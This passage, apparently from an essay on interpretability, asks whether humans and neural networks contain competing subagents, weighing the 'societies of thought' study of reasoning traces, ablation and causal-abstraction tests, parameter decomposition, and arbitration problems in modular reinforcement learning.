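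These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose three parts mildly favour applying for a job and a fourth strongly expects humiliation. A simple vote would favour applying, but a veto by the fourth part would prevent it. Unless the rule is fixed in advance, the model can fit either outcome.

### The evidence for human parts

Sotala cites neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. Research on the global workspace supports the idea that specialised processes compete for limited space, but it does not show that each process has its own cluster of beliefs and values, as the parts in his account do. That claim relies much more on experience with therapy and introspection.

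*Internal family systems therapy* (2022), an article in the Australian Psychological Society's magazine InPsych, calls IFS "evidence-based". Matuschak's *Internal family systems* summarises a pilot study by Haddock and colleagues in which 37 female college students with depression received either IFS or cognitive behavioural therapy. Symptoms declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

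Even a large successful trial would be weak evidence that parts exist, because a treatment can work for reasons other than the ones its theory gives. Sotala thinks that treating parts as real people makes the method more effective, even if they are not.

Introspection has a similar problem. One reader of the series reported that when they looked inward, agents appeared and started to argue. By this reader's account, the agents could not tell whether they represented real structures in the brain or were "just one fanciful part, that's engaged in puppet phantasy play".

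### A society of thought

The same question arises about *reasoning models*, language models that developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, called a *trace*, serves as working memory because the model reads it as it continues writing. Traces often resemble arguments, with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right".

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that simulated conversation between different perspectives makes these models good at reasoning. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several conventional chat models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each of four conversational behaviours appeared in each trace. The table compares each reasoning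 model with a conventional model derived from the same base. It shows the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that contained a given behaviour more than once, comparing answers to the same problem and adjusting for trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | +34.5 | +45.9 |
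| Shifts of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | Not given in the main results | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

These differences are large, and DeepSeek-R1 showed the behaviours more often on harder problems. But the definitions are broad. "Conflict of perspectives" includes corrections such as "No, actually...", so it would also cover a mathematician working alone who notices a mistake. Any training that made a model check its work more often would probably increase the number of conflicts counted.

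The judge also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a mostly favourable assessment, reads the averages off the study's chart as about 2.9 for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. In one trace, where a model rewrote a single sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, the judge found seven perspectives, including a "creative ideator" and a "semantic fidelity checker", which objected to words that added new ideas.

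Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82 per cent of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show whether the judge would recognise one author arguing with themselves. The judge also rated each perspective's personality, and *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that these ratings had less validation.

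### Does conversation improve the answer?

Kim and colleagues next used steering to test whether conversation improves reasoning. They worked with a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, the model solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 puzzles. Strengthening the feature raised this to 54.8 per cent, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

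Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours and added about six checks of the result per trace. In Countdown, it helps to try many combinations and check each one. A feature for surprise may simply make the model stop and try something else, whether or not the resulting text resembles a conversation.

The study's statistical analysis doesn't exclude this. It attributes a little over a fifth of the improvement to checking and three other problem-solving strategies, and the rest to a direct effect of the feature. It doesn't test whether that direct effect came through the conversational behaviours themselves. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that some unknown internal process might separately produce both the conversation and the better reasoning.

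The training experiments are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on Countdown with the reward

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{correct format}$$

where each term is 1 or 0. Nothing in the reward favours conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model asked and answered more questions and expressed more conflict. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

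Kim and colleagues infer from the lack of reconciliation that the approaches compete rather than work together. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't require the model to have competing parts. Two failed attempts at a Countdown puzzle usually can't be reconciled, and arithmetic determines which attempts succeed. By step 120, the traces used "we", which they interpret as two simulated personas recognising that they are a group, although mathematicians who write alone also use "we".

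In another experiment, they first trained copies of the model on worked solutions to the same puzzles, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then applied the reinforcement training. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

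The dialogue format therefore seems to help small models learn, although the two versions of Qwen eventually reached almost the same accuracy. Models trained on Countdown dialogues also learned to identify false political headlines faster than models without that training. This comparison included no models trained on monologues, so the advantage may come from practice on worked solutions in general.

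It is less clear how much conversation contributes to the success of large reasoning models. The study's abstract says that conversational behaviours and social roles "together account for the accuracy advantage". According to *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, the study's own analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the advantage to them, and this kind of analysis cannot prove causation.

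### One writer, several voices

A single process in a language model may write all the voices in a trace, just as a novelist can write a convincing quarrel without having a separate part of the mind for each character. For example, one model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote each of the study's training dialogues in full, including descriptions of characters such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, their lines, and the group's conclusion. The transcript alone gives no reason to think that this model contains one mechanism for the mathematician and another for the engineer.

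Language models can write such dialogues because they have learned to continue text by many kinds of people. A *persona* here is a simulated character with a consistent way of writing. The model can write the engineer's line and then the mathematician's, much as it can continue a play.

The dialogue can still be useful, because once the model has written "5 × 4 = 20, but we need 32", it can read the objection and try something else. A novelist may likewise find a better argument by writing both sides. So the evidence that dialogue helps is not evidence against the view that a single writer produces both voices.

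A network that simulates voices may also have real internal divisions. A novelist may have a detailed mental model of each character, and a language model may have features that become active for one persona and not another, or even separate mechanisms for different personas. Kim and colleagues' evidence for these possibilities differs greatly.

| Possibility | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| The text contains several simulated perspectives | Direct, from the judge's reading of the traces |
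| Features for different personas become active | Partial, from counts of personality and expertise features |
| Separable mechanisms produce different voices | None from the main experiments, which did not disable one voice to see whether the others survived |

A language model classified 5,455 of the smaller reasoning model's 32,768 features as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise, together almost two-thirds of the total. Strengthening the surprise feature activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features, after adjusting for length. But one of the personality features responds to "informal expressions of confusion or frustration". It could respond to an irritated remark in any voice, so counting such features doesn't show that each voice has its own set of features.

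Kim and colleagues also ran traces from several models through a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of personality and expertise features in Llama than the other models' traces did. This confirms that the text is varied, but it measures Llama's activations rather than DeepSeek-R1's, and Llama may represent several perspectives in a text whoever wrote it, as a person reading a quarrel can represent both sides.

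The voices also take turns, whereas the log-pooled personas in Lee and colleagues' theorems would all influence every word. The text does not show every conflict inside the network either, because information can affect an answer without being written down, as "spider" did in the J-space.

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists three explanations that fit the evidence. The model may repeat patterns of speech that have proved useful. It may internally represent several reasoning characters that exchange ideas. Or it may combine hypotheses and strategies in a way that only looks like conversation when written down. No other group appears to have published a replication yet, and repeating the same measurements would not show which explanation is right.

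Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces are discourse among simulated groups or one mind's simulation of such discourse. Two of them are less cautious in a later essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which describes a "society of thought debating inside every reasoning model", although the study's main comparison covered only two such models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, reads the study as a sign that smarter models tend to build "rich, multi-agent world models". A model could represent many agents in this way without being made up of them.

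### From human parts to network parts

The two subjects together suggest an argument for parts in language models:

1. Human minds have parts.
2. Language models learned from humans.
3. So language models have parts.

The first premise is plausible if a "part" is a learned pattern that becomes active in certain situations. If a part is a small agent with its own goals, neither therapy nor introspection gives good evidence for the premise, and Sotala rejects the idea of full subminds. But if parts are only learned patterns, the conclusion can't establish that there are subagents. Sotala's model is also not fully independent evidence about networks, because *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* constructs it from mechanisms already demonstrated in machine learning.

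The second premise is true only in a limited sense. Language models learn from the text people write, not from observing their brains. As Evans and colleagues put it, the models train on the "accumulated output of human social cognition". Much of the dialogue in that output is between different people. A model could therefore learn to write arguments from debates, plays and online discussions even if every human mind were completely unified.

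The conclusion also depends on the premise that a system which learns to reproduce another system's output acquires the same internal organisation. This is false in general, since a single network could learn to make the same moves as the switched pair of maze networks without containing two policies. Separate representations of a writer's conflicting motives might help a model predict an ambivalent letter, but researchers would have to look inside the model to show that it has them.

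Even an exact copy of a part of a human mind might behave differently in a neural network. Sotala thinks that when a stored pattern such as the confuser enters the workspace, other processes can change the rule that triggers it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so bringing a pattern into its J-space would not make the same lasting change.

Networks could still have parts even though this argument fails. The maze network learned nothing from human text, yet it may have conflicting drives. Evans and colleagues argue differently for a similar conclusion, that models rediscover social reasoning "through optimization pressure alone". But before Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B for correct answers, it had already learned to predict text that almost certainly included a lot of conversation.

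Researchers could test this claim by training a model on text without conversation and then applying the same reward. If questions and objections still became more common, the task itself would favour them. If not, the original model had probably drawn on conversations it had learned to imitate.

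## Telling discrete subagents from blended computation

An experiment can decide between two accounts of a network only if they predict different results. "The network contains competing subagents" and "the network performs one blended computation" are both too vague for that. Take a network that pursues two goals. On the discrete hypothesis, a researcher could name two sets of components, each of which works out its own preferences among the actions, and a rule turns the two lists of preferences into one action:

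$$z(x) = R\big(a(x),\, b(x)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the network's logits for input $x$, $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of the two sets, and $R$ is the arbitration rule. Changing one set does not change the other's output. Under the blended hypothesis, most components serve both goals, and no choice of two sets has these properties.

The equation means little by itself, because anyone can split a network's logits into two lists of numbers. The discrete hypothesis becomes testable once researchers specify, before the test, which components belong to each subagent. They also have to say which components the subagents may share, because two drives could use the same map of a maze and still have separate preferences about where to go.

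| Test | Prediction if the parts are discrete | Prediction if the computation is blended | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Each ability can fail while the other survives | Damage to one ability also harms the other | One system can lose its abilities unevenly |
| Two interventions at once | Changing one part leaves the other's output alone, and effects add up if the network sums votes | Effects depend on each other, unless the computation is itself a sum | The arbitration rule and the scale of measurement |
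| Graded conflict | An abrupt switch, if the stronger part takes all | A gradual change | One computation can switch abruptly, and separate parts can compromise |
| New contexts | The same components keep the same effect | Other components take over, or the effect changes | Methods for finding components give unstable results |
| Transfer to another network | The drive appears in the new network | Nothing useful happens | The connection to the new network may do the work |
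| Further training with changed consequences | The part finds a new way to its own result, even without reward for it | Changes follow the shared loss | Shared components pass on what the network learned for another purpose |

Only the test that changes consequences checks whether a part pursues a goal. The other tests check whether parts are separate, so two reflexes could pass all of them without pursuing a goal.

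### Damage that spares one ability

Psychologists have long reasoned from brain damage much as researchers now reason from ablation. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a *single dissociation*, which is weak evidence of separate systems because one task may demand more of the same system. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this pattern to a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking.

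Two patients with opposite patterns of impairment form a *double dissociation*, which psychologists have traditionally taken as evidence of separate modules. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient could read all regular and made-up words in a test but only 47 per cent of the irregular words. Another could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has one module for spelling rules and another for whole words, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

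Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained a double dissociation from a network that had no such modules. The network took in a word's letters, settled on its exact meaning with the help of a group of "clean-up" units, and then pronounced it. It lost mostly abstract words when Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, and mostly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units.

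Bullinaria explains that concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Neither part was dedicated to one kind of word, but someone who knew only the two patterns of loss might have concluded that the network had an abstract-word module and a concrete-word module.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired performance on abstract words more. But at every level of damage, some of the hundred copies were worse at concrete words, so random damage to a single set of connections produced both patterns. Damage to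 the connections among the meaning units impaired performance on concrete words more, which Malharin and colleagues interpret as a partial division of labour.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's result is mainly about whether to call the two damaged places modules, so he doesn't regard the result as a clear counterexample. He also warns that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. In simulations that he and Nick Chater ran, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as they made the networks larger. Avoiding this small-network effect can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. But Bullinaria also reports that a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation if the irregular items it learns are very frequent and the regular ones are rare.

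Differences in the amount of damage can also make two abilities look separate when they depend on the same units. Suppose performance on one task holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the other declines steadily. A lightly damaged network might score 95 per cent on the first task and 70 per cent on the second, and a heavily damaged one 5 and 30 per cent. The two networks have opposite strengths, but the lightly damaged one is better at both tasks. Researchers can guard against this by requiring each damaged network to beat the other at one task.

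Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general principle for discovering modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can be informative if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. The same reasoning applies to the maze network. If discrete parts would produce a double dissociation nine times in ten, and a blended network would do so three times in ten, finding this pattern only triples the odds in favour of discrete parts.

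Searching more thoroughly weakens the evidence further, because someone who tries thousands of sets of channels will probably find a few whose removal spares one ability by chance. Researchers therefore need to choose the sets using some mazes, test them on different mazes, and report what happens when they remove random sets of the same size.

Ablation results also depend on the method used. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with giving them values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because self-repair can compensate for the loss of a part that the network normally uses.

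### Whether two interventions add up

Turner's cheese vector and top-right vector had roughly additive effects on the maze network. Whether effects add depends mainly on the arbitration rule, so this result alone may not show that the network has two separate drives.

Suppose a cheese part adds 3 to the logit for "left" and a corner part adds 2 to the logit for "up". If the network sums them, "left" leads by 1. Removing the cheese part changes the lead by −3, removing the corner part changes it by +2, and removing both changes it by −1, the sum of the two separate changes.

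Now suppose the same two parts compete under a winner-take-all rule. "Left" leads by 3 because the corner part has no effect. Removing the corner part therefore changes nothing, while removing the cheese part lets the corner part win and changes the lead by −5. Removing both changes the lead by −3, although the separate effects sum to −5. The effects fail to add even though the parts are as separate as before. Conversely, a blended formula that adds a term for cheese to a term for the corner would pass the test.

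The choice of scale can also create an interaction. In the example with summed votes, the probability of "left" is 73 per cent. Removing the cheese part lowers it by 61 percentage points, removing the corner part raises it by 22, and removing both lowers it by 23. The separate changes add up to a fall of 39 points rather than 23, so a researcher who measured probabilities would find an interaction that doesn't exist in the logits.

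A more informative test is whether intervening on one part changes what the other computes. If the parts are separate, it shouldn't, whatever the arbitration rule. If silencing the supposed corner part also changes the cheese part's output, then either the two share machinery or one responds to the other. Distinguishable components can respond to each other in this way. For example, if researchers ablate the copy-suppressing head in layer 10 of GPT-2, the copied word stays likely and the copy-suppressing head in layer 11 suppresses it more. Additivity is therefore most useful after other tests have established the parts, when it can help identify the rule that combines them.

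### Smooth and abrupt responses

Researchers could also make a conflict gradually stronger, for example by moving the cheese away from the fork one square at a time. If two parts compete and the stronger one alone determines the move, the network should favour the cheese up to some distance and the corner beyond it. A blended computation might shift gradually from one to the other.

A sharp switch or a smooth blend in behaviour doesn't reliably show whether a network contains separate subagents. Language models given a mixture of two countries' embeddings settle abruptly on one, which a single computation can do. Separate parts whose logits are added together can shift smoothly between options or favour a compromise. An experiment also needs an option between the extremes. At a fork with two exits, the mouse can take only one, so its path will look like a sharp choice whatever happens inside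 the network.

Averages can also make an abrupt switch look gradual. If the preference switched abruptly and completely in each of ten mazes, at a distance of one square in the first, two squares in the second, and so on up to ten, the average probability of seeking the cheese would fall by a steady ten percentage points per square. Researchers therefore have to look for the switch in each maze separately. They also have to look at the logits instead of the moves, because sampling from the same probabilities can send the mouse either way.

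An abrupt switch would be good evidence of selection between outcomes. It would say much less about whether separate parts had produced the candidates.

### New contexts, other networks and new consequences

The discrete hypothesis predicts that the same components will have the same effect in new settings. A component that has its effect only in the mazes where researchers found it is therefore a poor candidate for a drive. GPT-2's supposed truth-favouring heads failed a test of this kind, because they suppressed the copied answer even when it was true.

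If researchers search again in each new context and find different components, the difference may come from the search rather than the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples in a search with equivalent ones can yield substantially different *circuits*, sets of connected components that reproduce a behaviour. Paraphrasing the prompts can have the same effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the components they first found and measuring what those components do in the new context.

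Researchers should also judge a component by its effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an attention head that helps a model complete a sentence with the right name. The head kept this role across different sentence templates, although the signals it carried could be entirely different. A researcher who required identical signals would wrongly conclude that the head had changed its role.

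Moving a part to another network is a harder test. If cheese-seeking is a module, transferring it to a maze network that ignores cheese should make that network seek cheese. The transferred part should do nothing useful if cheese-seeking depends on weights throughout the original network.

Discrete subagents are hard to tell from blended computation because two networks can do the same task with different internal arrangements. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined thirty small recurrent networks that track whether a sequence so far has an odd or even number of ones. All were 100 per cent accurate, but the smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

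A part moved from one network to another would need an adapter to translate between their activations. If researchers train the adapter to make the transfer succeed, the adapter itself may learn to seek cheese. For a fair comparison, they could attach randomly chosen components through an adapter of the same size, trained the same way. A failed transfer is less informative than a successful one, because a real module can fail if the adapter is poor.

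Retraining a network after changing what its actions do is meant to show whether a part has a goal of its own. Retraining the maze network to reach cheese with reversed controls can't show this, because the training adjusts all its parts to reduce the same loss. To separate a part's goal from the reward, researchers would have to train the network to use the new controls for one goal, then test whether it uses them for another. For example, they could reward the mouse only for reaching a coloured square, then put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse uses the new controls to reach the cheese.

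Even if cheese-seeking worked with the new controls, there would be a simpler explanation than a part that learns to serve its own goal. Cheese-seeking may rely on components that turn a chosen route into moves, and those components adapted to the new controls while the agent was trained to reach the coloured square. A cheese-seeking part that shared nothing with the rest of the network would have received no useful correction from that training and would probably fail. In a network trained by gradient descent, the test is therefore more likely to reveal shared components than a part that learns to serve its own goal. A drive can still influence its own training indirectly, by leading the agent into some situations and away from others, as shard theorists suggest.

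### Checking a network against a stated algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole hypothesis about a network at once. Researchers write a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

For the maze network, the algorithm might compute one preference based on the cheese and another based on the corner, then follow the stronger one. Researchers run the network on a maze where the cheese is to the left and copy the activations that supposedly hold the cheese preference. They then insert these activations while running the network on a second maze, where the cheese is upwards. If the copied cheese preference is stronger than the corner preference, the algorithm predicts that the mouse will now go left. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's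 behavior matches the algorithm's prediction. Mini and colleagues did something similar, with a less complete algorithm, when they swapped the eleven cheese channels between mazes.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually look for it with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a map that makes the swaps succeed. Its standard form assumes that different variables occupy separate coordinates, so a test of an algorithm with two separate preferences presupposes some of the separateness it is supposed to detect.

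Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a good match may be far from unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own, and these averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each.

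They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Algorithms for XOR can differ greatly. One checks for "the first input only" and "the second input only" and answers 1 if either check succeeds, which resembles two specialised parts. Another checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are.

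When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones might behave differently. Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits are not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer, and less common when its confidence was high. This makes competing drives harder to study,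 because a network has low confidence when the conflict between them is close.

Another limit comes from the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, every output is reachable from each layer, and the network gives the right answers.

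If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm, and output activations that make the network give the desired answer. The map then does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a complicated map, the swaps reached 100 per cent accuracy even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

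Restricting the map to simple linear functions rules out that proof, but not every false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still make gender seem to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

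Suppose the gender unit has a value of −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A separate number direction has a value of −0.5 for any singular subject, and the model would produce a plural verb if that value rose above zero. The map combines the two into one coordinate along the diagonal halfway between them. Swapping that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 1. The number value goes from −0.5 to +0.5, so the verb becomes plural every time, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

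Such false matches also occurred in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They could occur in a maze network too. One direction might encode only that cheese is near, and an unrelated direction might make the mouse go up. A map that combined the two would appear to show a cheese drive.

A claim about mechanisms must succeed under intervention, but that success is not enough to establish it. Researchers can make the test stricter by using simple maps, applying the same procedure to a network with random weights, and testing the discrete and blended algorithms on inputs where they predict different moves. If both algorithms match the network equally well, the experiment does not favour either.

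### Splitting the weights into small pieces

The tests so far depend on somebody choosing which components might form a part. *Parameter decomposition* tries to find the pieces from the weights themselves, without starting from a list of goals. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices:

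$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece $c$ responds to one direction $V_c$ in the layer's input and writes to one direction $U_c$ in the layer's output. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input.

A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the unnecessary pieces in various combinations and penalises any change in the model's output. It chooses some combinations at random and others *adversarially*, by searching for the ones that change the output most. This catches pieces that look dispensable only because they cancel each other. Removing two pieces with large, opposite contributions changes nothing, but removing just one changes the output, so the method has to count both as necessary.

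Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed it up to 38,912 pieces, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 were needed for each token, about 2 per cent of those in use. Many had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so researchers who treat each head as a unit may be dividing the model in the wrong places.

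Allowing the method four times as many pieces did not make it use more, which suggests that the number of pieces it uses reflects something about the model. The team also changed part of how the model handles emoticons by editing pieces by hand.

The decomposition is still approximate. With all the pieces in place, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that the method marked as necessary, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A moderate adversarial search for damaging combinations changed the output somewhat, but a long search destroyed it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable.

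Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they train the pieces to be sparse. This makes it less surprising that they find few pieces necessary, although the attempt could have failed if the model had needed most of its weights for every token.

These pieces are far from being subagents. A piece that responds to "it" performs one small step of a calculation and cannot detect the effects of its output. Even 205 pieces working together on a token may be a single computation with 205 steps. A subagent would have to be a much larger group that worked together across many situations and adjusted its output to the consequences. The team has a method for grouping pieces but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable on their own.

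Parameter decomposition could still help to find subagents if they exist. Researchers could list the pieces that a network needs when only one of its goals is relevant, do the same for its other goal, and compare the lists. If each list had 200 pieces and they shared 190, the 10 unique to each would hardly count as separate parts. If they shared only 20, the 180 unique to each would be good candidates to test as subagents.

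### A protocol for an agent with two goals

Suppose researchers train a neural network to control a simulated delivery robot, with rewards for delivering parcels and for recharging the battery. The network's input is a picture of the floor that also shows the battery level. Some floors have moving belts that carry the robot along, so the shortest route isn't always the best. The researchers want to know whether the trained network contains a parcel subagent and a charger subagent.

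The researchers begin with floors where only one goal matters, because the battery is full or there is no parcel. On half of these floors, they use parameter decomposition or ablation to identify the components that each goal needs. They list separately the components that both goals need, such as those that detect walls. They then freeze the two remaining sets and write down what results they would count as success.

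Next, they silence each set on the other half of the floors, using two ablation methods, and compare the damage with the damage from silencing random sets of the same size. They also check whether silencing one set leaves the other's output unchanged on new floors where the parcel and the charger lie in opposite directions.

To test for goals, they silence the parcel set and place belts between the robot and the charger in arrangements not used in training. The weights stay fixed, and the belts are visible in the picture. A charger subagent should now favour a detour, while a reflex would still favour the direct route.

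The researchers repeat the procedure on several networks with different random starting weights. They also run it on a machine made of two separately trained networks and a switch, which they know has two parts. If the procedure fails to find the parts there, its failure to find them in the trained robot would not be evidence that the robot lacks them.

The table gives some invented results. Without any damage, the robot succeeds at each task 95 per cent of the time.

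| Parcel set silenced: deliveries, recharges | Charger set silenced: deliveries, recharges | Successful detours to the charger | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 93% | 94%, 12% | 88% | Discrete subagents |
| 10%, 93% | 94%, 12% | 15% | Separate drives that work as reflexes |
| 45%, 50% | 48%, 44% | Not applicable | Blended computation |
| 20%, 90% | 55%, 40% | 60% | Neither |

The first result would support discrete subagents only if the sets also kept their roles on new floors and random sets did worse. A full case would need the same detour test for the parcel set. The third result would favour blended computation if the procedure had found the two parts in the switched machine and wider searches of the robot's network had found no better sets. The last result leaves the question open. Ablating the parcel set leaves recharging intact, but ablating the charger set harms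 both abilities, which could mean that the charger set includes some shared machinery or that deliveries demand more of a common system. The question would also stay open if the two methods of ablation disagreed, or if several quite different pairs of sets passed equally well.

Even the first result does not show how far the two subagents overlap. Suppose the researchers add a new kind of belt, which moves the robot only every other turn, and train the network further on deliveries alone. If the robot then also handles these belts on its way to the charger, the two goals probably share the components that plan routes, so the subagents overlap. A developer might be able to remove the goal of delivering parcels, but could not remove the ability to plan deliveries without damaging the robot's ability to reach the charger.

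## Which lessons about arbitration carry over

If the delivery robot had two separately trained networks, one to deliver parcels and one to recharge, a designer would have to combine their outputs into one movement. The combined robot could then fail in ways that neither network would alone. Researchers know several such failures from *modular reinforcement learning*, in which a designer builds one agent from several learners, called modules, and gives each its own reward. Each failure depends on some feature of the design, so the lesson applies to a network trained as a whole only if that network has the same feature.

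### Units

Suppose an agent can go left, take the middle path or go right. Module A assigns these options values of 10, 6 and 0, and module B assigns them 0, 6 and 9. An agent that adds the values takes the middle path, which totals 12, while an agent that follows the single highest value goes left. Now suppose B's designer changes the units of B's reward, which triples its values to 0, 18 and 27. The order and proportions of B's values stay the same, but both rules now pick right. The adding rule picks the middle path only if B's original values are multiplied by a factor between two-thirds and 2.

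Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated the problem in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In a small grid world, a simulated rabbit had to find food and avoid a wolf. The food module received 1 point when the rabbit ate and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module received −1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and 0.1 for every step on which it didn't. The agent added the modules' values. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10, as if the module came from a programmer who used a different scale, the rabbit's final score was lower.

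No formula for combining the values can fully solve this. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that choosing an action from the preferences of separately rewarded modules is a form of voting, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore applies. As Simpkins and Isbell restate the argument, a good arbitration rule should have five properties:

- It works for any set of modules.
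- If every module prefers the same action, the agent takes that action.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on how the modules rate a third.
- Rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- No module always gets its way.

If there are three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. An obvious remedy for the units problem shows why the properties are hard to combine. The agent could stretch each module's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. For left, middle and right, A's values become 1, 0.6 and 0, and B's become 0, 0.67 and 1, so the agent chooses the middle, with a total of 1.27, whatever the original units were. But suppose the agent can also reverse, which A values at 0 and B at −90. A's stretched values stay the same, but B's become 0.91, 0.97 and 1. Left now has a total of 1.91 and the middle only 1.57, so the agent goes left. Adding an option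 that neither module favours has changed the choice between two others.

Multiplying the modules' values would avoid the problem, because tripling B's values would triple every product. This works only if no value is negative and zero is a fixed point on each scale. The wolf module has negative rewards, so multiplying doesn't work for every set of modules.

Simpkins and Isbell gave up the last property instead. They added an arbitrator with its own reward, which learned to give control of the rabbit to the wolf module when the wolf was close and to the food module otherwise. Multiplying the wolf module's reward by 10 did no harm. However, the arbitrator's reward was the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to compare the agents, so the arbitrator, unlike the additive agent, trained directly on the test measure. The experiment shows that a designer can avoid the units problem by specifying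 how to trade food against safety, but not that an arbitrator can work out the right trade-off from the modules' values.

In a network trained as a whole, the loss specifies the trade-off. Suppose the network's logits are $a + kb$, where $k$ sets the scale of B's contribution. On an example with a known right answer, the slope of the usual loss is

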